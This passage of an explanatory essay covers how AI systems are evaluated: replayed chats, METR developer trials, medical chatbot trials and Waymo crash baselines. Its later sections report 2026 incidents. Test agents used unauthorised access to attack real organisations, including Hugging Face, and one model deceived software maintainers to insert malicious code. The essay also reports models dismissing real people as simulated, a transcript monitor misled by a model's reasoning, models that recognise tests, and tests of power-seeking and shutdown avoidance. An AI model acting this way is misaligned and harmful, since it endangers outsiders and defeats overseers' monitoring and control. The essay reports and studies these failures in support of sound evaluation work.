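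Another advantage of replay is that models are less likely to recognise it as a test. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts from conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of them as tests, compared with only about 5 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, replaying real conversations should give a more accurate result.

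### Conversations that outsiders can use

Researchers outside the companies can't normally replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the anonymised text.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with ChatGPT's real traffic. They call the predictions surprisingly accurate, but the range that held 95 per cent of them was wide: 1.04 orders of magnitude either side of the real rate, or up to about eleven times too high or too low. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not to check whether a company has met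 a limit of, say, 50 bad replies per 100,000. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic.

WildChat also differs from much current use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a single greeting. The errors were much larger for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks. People who volunteer their conversations for publication may also leave out sensitive subjects.

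A public set of everyday requests lets anyone test models from competing companies on the same requests. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding bad behaviour, for the 11 models that appeared in both. They admit that the judge was an OpenAI model and might favour other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

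### Who holds the records and who grades them

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against comparing systems with data collected for another purpose. Their main example is California's reports on how often self-driving systems disengaged during road tests. One company might test on quiet roads and another in a busy city, so a lower rate doesn't show that a car is safer. Chatbot logs have the same problem. A company with many programmers among its customers will record different failures from one with many students, even if both use the same model.

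Lin and colleagues also point out that the company running a system usually has the best data and an interest in the result. OpenAI's replay study shows why this matters even when a company behaves well. The researchers had recorded one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, an error that made their method look better. They found, corrected and disclosed the mistake. An outsider could not have recalculated the rate, because only OpenAI had the conversations. The company had publicly registered its predictions and scoring rules, which helped by making them harder to change quietly afterwards. Giving an independent auditor supervised access to a sample of conversations would help more.

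Using models as graders is especially unreliable when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are bad, and the grader catches them all but also wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand. About 100 of the 110 replies it flags will be false alarms. A comparison between two models may still be valid if the grader makes the same mistakes with both, but not if it flags more of the new model's good replies because of their style. People therefore need to check many of the flagged replies, which is difficult when the company has promised that nobody will read them.

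A grader may also check for a narrower problem than a reader expects. In about 0.3 per cent of replies, GPT-5.4 presented something as true when its own reasoning indicated it was false. The European broadcasters' much higher figure also covered missing sources and honest mistakes, so the two findings are compatible.

### Popular use and good use

OpenAI describes requests for information and advice as growing and highly rated. This is good evidence that people like the answers, but weaker evidence that the answers are right, since people often ask about things they don't know. Similarly, the residents of Nantes liked their loggias despite the overheating.

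Frequent use is also ambiguous, because a student may return to a chatbot every evening either because it explains algebra well or because it does their homework for them. Either habit would increase the share of messages about education. Williams and colleagues counted encouraging emotional reliance as a failure, but a user who relied on ChatGPT emotionally might well rate it highly and return the next day.

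A grader who reads the whole conversation can catch some of these problems, but can't see what happened next. If someone asks about a rash, gets a confident wrong answer and thanks the chatbot, the conversation will probably look like a success, because the log won't record what the rash turned out to be.

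## What trials and outcome figures show

Researchers can only learn what a person's rash turned out to be by following up after the chatbot conversation ends. Someone can use a chatbot that generally answers well and still end up no better off. They may leave out an important symptom or misread the reply. They may trust a wrong answer because the last five were right, or spend so long checking a correct one that they would have been quicker without the chatbot.

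In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign people at random to use the AI system or do without it, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the system. This avoids a weakness of conversation logs, where people choose when to use a chatbot. Trials are slow, though, so the AI in them is often out of date by the time the results appear. If nobody can run a trial, researchers can still count outcomes, such as crashes per mile, and compare them with similar figures for people who did without the system.

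### Developers who thought they were faster

Between February and June 2025, the testing group METR ran a trial with sixteen experienced open-source developers. They brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* that the developers expected to finish sooner with AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), yet the developers still believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken about 48.

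The result is dated, because the tools were those of early 2025. The participants also had unusually little to gain, since they knew their own code better than any AI did. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments that found large benefits. In one, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a single JavaScript task 55.8 per cent faster. The other covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company and found an average gain of 26 per cent, mostly among junior staff. Senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. The three results are compatible, and a company estimating AI's effect on its own programmers should look first at who took part.

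The finding about self-assessment has lasted better. Developers who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped them, so a survey in which users say a tool saves them time is weak evidence that it does.

### Why the follow-up couldn't settle it

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and many now used *agents*, AI tools that carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions. These are the raw results that METR (2026) published in February:

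| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result would establish a speed-up even if the trial had run without problems. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

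A trial could understate how much time AI saves if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and nine hours on each of the other three, which is 34 per cent of the total time. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 10 per cent.

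METR therefore thinks that AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026 and that its figures are likely to be too low, but it calls them only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was. Timing was also difficult, because developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so a trial today would probably find a bigger effect, but recruiting people willing to work without them would also be harder.

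Researchers have ways round this, each with a drawback. They could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which stops people from holding any back, but those tasks may not be the ones developers do at work. They could pay participants more and run shorter experiments. Or they could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, although even more people would refuse to join.

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but their results are much less credible. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI tools had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The lower figure for value is reasonable, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise not have thought worth doing. But METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Respondents also thought AI had already made their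 work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial. The survey covered different people and a different question from the trial, so the results don't contradict each other, but the mismatch is a reason to discount the higher figures.

Timing the person who writes the code can also miss extra work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records that the company Faros collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. These records don't come from a trial, and teams that adopted AI heavily may have changed in other ways too. Still, a manager who counted only finished code would have reported a success and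 missed the extra work for reviewers.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

The clearest evidence that a good model can fail to help its users comes from medicine. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an Oxford-led trial that gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants were asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most people was a search engine.

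When the researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the people without a chatbot.

The transcripts suggest what went wrong. Many people began with only part of the story, as patients often do, and the models did not always ask for the rest. In most conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but it was often one of several suggestions and the person did not include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described much the same signs of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a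 dark room.

The participants did not have the symptoms they were describing. Somebody with a real headache can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. The models are also old now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a higher score on medical exams would not by itself close the gap, because the models already had enough medical knowledge. The team also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by an AI model, a cheap and common way to test a chatbot, but the simulations did not predict the failures that real people had.

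### AI inside the clinic

AI has done better in studies where the user was a professional and the software was built into their routine. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe one such tool, AI Consult, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult read a clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a likely serious mistake. Clinicians didn't have to decide what to ask or when, a step that had caused so much trouble in the Oxford trial.

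The study compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors graded records from a sample of the visits. Clinicians who had the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. These gains also depended on Penda coaching its staff and encouraging them to act on the tool's warnings.

A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could lower the number of errors a grader finds without changing the treatment, so fewer recorded errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients. When the clinics asked patients how they had recovered, there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The study could have missed a small benefit, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, and detecting one would take a very large number of patients. OpenAI supplied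 the model and helped to run the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

The evidence on health outcomes is stronger in breast screening. In January 2026 *The Lancet* published the main results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and rated each scan for risk, so that most scans needed only one reader. Over the next two years, the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which are cancers found between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them. There were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

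That is 12 per cent fewer, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial is good evidence that screening with AI was not much worse, but only weak evidence that it was better. Since AI also cut the number of readings by about 44 per cent, a health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt it without waiting for proof that it benefits patients. MASAI tested specialised image software, so we can learn little from it about chatbots, but researchers could use the same design to test them if they were willing to wait as long for results.

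### Counting crashes by the mile

A passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't have to ask a good question or interpret an answer. The outcome is whether the car arrives safely, and the company can count every mile. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they were in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have been.

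Nobody observed those human drivers directly. Waymo's researchers estimated their crash rate in several steps:

1. They took crashes reported to the police in the areas where Waymo operates, along with official estimates of how far people drive there. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways.
2. They raised the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.
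3. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.
4. They counted crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is no worse than they are, although it would look twice as bad beside the figure for crashes.

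The results, in injury crashes per million miles, were as follows:

| City | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's own rate is much the same everywhere, so the size of the improvement depends mostly on the human baseline, which is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's estimate of that baseline is therefore the most important thing to check for anyone who doubts the 82 per cent figure.

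The allowance for unreported crashes does not matter much. Without it, the baseline would fall to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower. Waymo made no such allowance for crashes in which an airbag went off, and its rate for those was 82 per cent lower.

### An outside check

Waymo produced these figures itself, although the crash reports and mileage data are public and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has now made a separate comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crashes up to the end of 2024, when Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver.

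The three researchers handled unreported crashes differently. Companies with driverless cars had to tell the federal government about very slight bumps that most people would never report to the police. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, and excluded 78 per cent as too minor. That left 64 crashes by driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower.

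The judgements were subjective, and the mileage still came from Waymo. No other company published enough mileage for the researchers to include, so the result can't be extended to robotaxis in general. The Austin figure, 3 per cent worse than the human rate, is based on two crashes.

In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had only 35 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers. They put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's estimate of 6.71. The under-reporting allowance explains part of that gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its cars work. Waymo's choice seems fairer for judging its cars, but a fivefold difference between two careful estimates is a good reason to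 treat the 90 per cent figure for San Francisco with caution. Even against the lower human rate, Waymo's rate of injury crashes there was about three-quarters lower, though this is based on only five crashes.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. This lowers Waymo's injury rate even if its cars drive no better. But it can't explain most of the difference, because airbags also go off in empty cars, and crashes that set off airbags fell about as much as crashes that caused injuries.

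Neither study shows much about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo says it still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

### The freeway restriction

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of Route 101 that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Interstate 280, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo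 on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that nobody had crashed or been hurt on Route 101. It then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, which the order did not cover.

The 82 per cent figure is good evidence about ordinary streets, but it does not cover freeways. Waymo left freeways out because it had driven too few miles on them for a comparison, and Teoh and colleagues left them out because Waymo had no driverless cars there during their study. The regulator was therefore not ignoring relevant statistics when it responded to the viral video.

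The crash rate would not have settled the matter even if it had included freeways. A car that enters a closed lane and leaves without crashing adds nothing to a crash rate, although it endangers the workers there. The department was also dealing with a recurring fault. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May after several cars entered construction zones, and later resumed it. When a fault recurs after a repair, a regulator can tell without a crash rate that the repair did not work. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problem.

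The restriction was narrow and did not affect the city service. That seems a sensible use of both kinds of evidence, since the crash record supports running the cars on city streets and the incidents concerned freeways.

### Compared with what?

Every figure in these studies is a comparison, and a different comparison could have led to a different conclusion. The fairest comparison is usually with whatever people would otherwise use, which was mostly a search engine for the Oxford participants and the same clinician without the software for patients in Nairobi. AI Consult would have looked worse against a leading specialist, but few of those patients could have seen one. The choice of comparison also mattered for the new flats, which people compared with a shanty town.

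Critics disagree about whether the average driver is a high enough standard for driverless cars. That average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. Streetsblog (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in its headline on the insurers' study. Teoh and colleagues also write that crashing less often than humans does not make a car "safe". But Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes thousands of deaths.

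Both sides have a point because they are considering different decisions. For a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, the right baseline is average driving, drunk drivers included, because that is mostly what robotaxis would replace. A careful, sober driver deciding whether to leave the car at home would gain less than 82 per cent. How much less is hard to work out because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re did use a tougher baseline, drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Injury claims against Waymo were 90 per cent lower than for those drivers and 92 per cent lower than for drivers overall, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

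Some passengers would not otherwise have driven, and a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus or train ride may add a car to the road. Empty cars driving to pick up passengers also add miles. At the rates in Waymo's table, its cars could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose. That margin easily allows for empty miles, but a trip that replaces no human driving adds risk however well the car drives.

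The right baseline also changes as people adopt a technology. METR's developers were reluctant to work without AI even for pay, so a comparison with no AI is becoming less relevant to how they work now. A company whose programmers already use an agent needs to know whether a new one is better, and could find out by assigning the two at random. It would probably find volunteers easily, since nobody would have to give up AI.

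### Where trials and benchmark scores agree

Benchmarks and trials have often pointed in the same direction. As models got better at coding tests, METR's estimates moved from a slowdown towards a speed-up. GPT-4o did well on medical questions and also helped the clinicians in Nairobi, though the 16 per cent reduction in diagnostic errors was much smaller than its exam results might suggest.

Test scores and trial results differ most when the benefit depends on an untrained user. In the Oxford trial, the extreme case, the same models scored about 95 per cent alone and under 35 per cent when people used them. Scores and results can also differ when the user is already very good at the job, as in METR's first trial, because a model can pass a difficult test and still have little to add. A hospital that wants to offer patients a chatbot should therefore give far more weight to a trial with patients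 than to an exam score, while a buyer of software that works without supervision can rely more on tests, provided they resemble the work.

Waymo's researchers ran a test of this kind by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and putting the company's software in the place of the human drivers. The software avoided all of the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's later road record, with 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, fits those results well. But the researchers built the test from crashes that people had caused, so it was poorly suited to finding mistakes that people seldom make, such as driving into a closed lane and doing so again after a repair.

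## When the best or the worst case matters more than the typical one

A crash rate could not tell California's regulator whether Waymo's cars would stay out of closed lanes. Some decisions about AI have the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose 100 million people each have one conversation a day with a chatbot and gain a dollar from it. Over ten years the gain comes to $365 billion. If just one of those 365 billion conversations helps somebody cause a disaster that costs a trillion dollars, the world would have been better off without the chatbot, even though practically every user was satisfied. (The figures are invented.)

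In principle, the usage-weighted rate can allow for this by counting worse failures more heavily, so that a trillion-dollar loss would dominate the sum. But nobody can estimate that loss from a sample of ordinary conversations, because the sample will almost certainly miss the conversation that causes it. So a company could measure typical behaviour very accurately and still not know whether it should release the system.

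### What a determined user could obtain

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. Asking the free app would be a poor test, because the app may send the question to a weaker model, a filter may block the answer, and the tester will probably give up after a few refusals. A criminal can pay for the best version, give it tools, reword the request and keep only the attempt that works. If the default configuration succeeds 2 per cent of the time, someone who can try a hundred times and check the results has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. The criminal may also find a way round the filter.

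Safety evaluators therefore work hard at elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, describes its practice in its *Incident Report*. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. It also gave the models internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI called these choices common practice in testing advanced models and acknowledged that the public doesn't get models in this form.

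A high score in such a test proves that the ability exists, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because somebody else may find a better way to use the model, as outsiders did when they wrote a new harness for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators are looking for an upper bound, but they can measure only the best result anyone has managed so far. They need to allow for a margin above that result and to say how hard they tried.

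According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. Acting without proof that the models would help is reasonable when the harm could kill a great many people, though nobody would apply this standard to spelling mistakes. The drawback is that a biology student with an innocent question may run into the same safeguards.

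An upper bound is also a poor forecast of what will happen, because it doesn't account for how many people would attempt the crime or whether they would have the skill and patience of a professional evaluator. And the model might do something harmful that nobody asked for. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from alignment tests, which have to establish whether it will misbehave. For alignment tests, evaluators also need to know how often the model would misbehave.

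### How little a clean test proves about rare failures

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent.

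| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

A failure that happens once in a million uses would not show up in 3,000 tests about 99.7 per cent of the time. But with 100 million uses a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. A company can probably tolerate 100 rude replies a day, but not 100 sets of usable instructions for a weapon.

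The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to three thousand. And the bound doesn't cover anything real users do that no tester thought of.

Engineers can sometimes avoid running millions of trials by understanding what causes a failure, as they did with the joints at Ronan Point. Researchers understand the inside of a large AI model much less well than engineers understand a concrete joint, so they still depend heavily on counting failures in trials.

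### Forecasting failures from near misses

Testers can get more out of a small sample by measuring how close each request came to causing a failure. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, a single trial will almost certainly make the request look harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has four steps:

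1. Collect, say, 1,000 requests of the kind the system will receive, and estimate the elicitation probability of each. The direct way is to ask every question many times. A cheaper way is to read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. Keep the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Plot those probabilities against how rare such requests are. On a suitable scale the points fall roughly on a straight line.
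4. Extend the line to estimate the probability for the most dangerous of, say, 100,000 requests.

The scale is −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the elicitation probability. It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums. A straight line on this scale means that −log *p* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a 10^−4 probability of producing a bad answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−3. With ten times as many requests, the 4 in the exponent has shrunk by a quarter to 3. Two more tenfold increases at the same rate shrink it to 2.25 and then about 1.69, so the forecast for the most dangerous request in 100,000 is 10^−1.69, or about 2 per cent. Testers might see no bad answers in 1,000 single trials and still have good reason to expect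 some after release.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that are now old. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, and over a wider range of settings 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones, were too low 72 per cent of the time.

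They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down when developers had set it up for different jobs, such as sales or medical advice. Forecasts of how many of these set-ups would lead to a bad choice were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The test used multiple-choice questions, though, and a model that picks the wrong option may not behave that way when doing real work.

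A factor of ten is a large error, and a company that forecasts one serious failure a month should prepare for ten. But without the forecast, 3,000 clean tests would leave the company with a much wider range of possible failure rates, so the method looks worth using as an early warning. The researchers never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their sample, so the method has not been checked at anything like the scale of a popular chatbot. They also drew the test requests and the "deployment" requests from the same source. If criminals change their requests in response to the model, or customers start using it for something new, the line may no longer apply.

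### Test agents in real systems

In 2026 several AI agents did serious damage, or tried to, in circumstances their developers had not thought to sample. Their cybersecurity tests required them to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network, and they went on to attack real organisations.

The largest incident was in July, at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to complete properly. METR had access to over a thousand full transcripts but had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse them,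 and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In July the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue with the task. Claude Mythos 5 was the worst case. When researchers replayed parts of its run with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

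UK AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July. It had run one challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived its maintainers. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI blamed several things besides the model, including its own decision to allow internet access and monitoring that wasn't designed to catch this. Some tasks had also wrongly appeared impossible, but that can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

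In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then studied the model in simulated versions of AISI's test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models.

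OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran these tests without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic believes that the filters on its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but said it couldn't yet tell how likely it was there.

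Anthropic's other results weaken its reassurance a little. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 ordinary software and data tasks that could not be finished without crossing a boundary, and the model tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs. Programmers sometimes set agents such tasks by accident. The newer Claude Opus 5 tried in 15 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem, at least in the situations they test.

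### Why chat records could not have predicted this

A typical chatbot conversation lasts a few messages, whereas each run behind Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work on an offensive hacking task, with filters off. Such runs make up almost none of everyday use, so even a failure rate of one in five would add almost nothing to a usage-weighted average. Replaying old chats with a new model would not have revealed the problem either, because a replay normally generates only the next reply. The people harmed or at risk, such as the maintainers of the software project, were not users of the system, so an average over users' conversations does not count them.

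How rare these failures are depends on what we count. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work, and found seven runs of this severity, or about one in 69 million. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 per cent of runs. In a simulation in which another model was trying to provoke bad behaviour, Anthropic recorded at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of Mythos 5's runs. These figures cover different models and definitions, so they aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the behaviour was common under certain rare conditions, so running millions more ordinary conversations would have been a very slow way to find it.

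Records of monitored use by a developer's own staff can help reveal worst-case behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared only when Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring, after a 24-hour review. The article argues for releasing models in stages and watching them closely at each one. That seems right, because long runs by employees resemble the dangerous conditions much more closely than a sample of chats does.

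Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious of the company's own incidents. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Anthropic also had to choose between two versions of Mythos 5 before release. One had some training on impossible tasks, in which the model earned a reward only for accepting that it could not finish. The other, without this training, did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks dropping the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad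 behaviour. Employees' everyday experience was good evidence of what customers would like, but it couldn't show what the model would do after twenty hours on an impossible task.

### When a model recognises a test

Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, and that a dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release. The rule of 3/*n* does not protect against this. We learn very little from three million clean tests if the model recognises them as tests and behaves differently elsewhere, as Volkswagen's cars did.

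Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describes test scenarios that none of the models studied could reliably tell apart from real deployment data. This helps, but a newer model may notice clues these models missed, so evaluators would have to repeat the check for each new model.

The incidents of 2026 showed the opposite problem, as the models treated real systems as a test and behaved worse because of it. In every run of Anthropic's simulation where the model took a severely harmful action, it also stated that the situation was fake in some way. In 76 per cent of these runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. The model was right that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic admits that it can't separate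 this belief from a willingness to do harm. A test like this could therefore overstate how often the model would attack a real company.

The result still matters, because in the real incidents Mythos 5 gave much the same excuse and was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks it is in a simulation. An agent that behaves well only when it correctly judges what is real needs very good judgement, which Mythos 5 lacked.

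Evaluators now have to trade realism against safety. AISI's open internet connection made its test more realistic but put real people at risk. The institute has since decided that testers must justify internet access, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. For its pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra, it had other AI models simulate the entire outside world, which was safe but gave Astra more chance of noticing that it was being tested.

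In OpenAI's own test, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol. Both results may be correct, because the scenarios were different. A regulator who had seen only OpenAI's result could easily have assumed that Astra would stay within its authorised target even in the worst case.

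### What the EU AI Act requires before and after release

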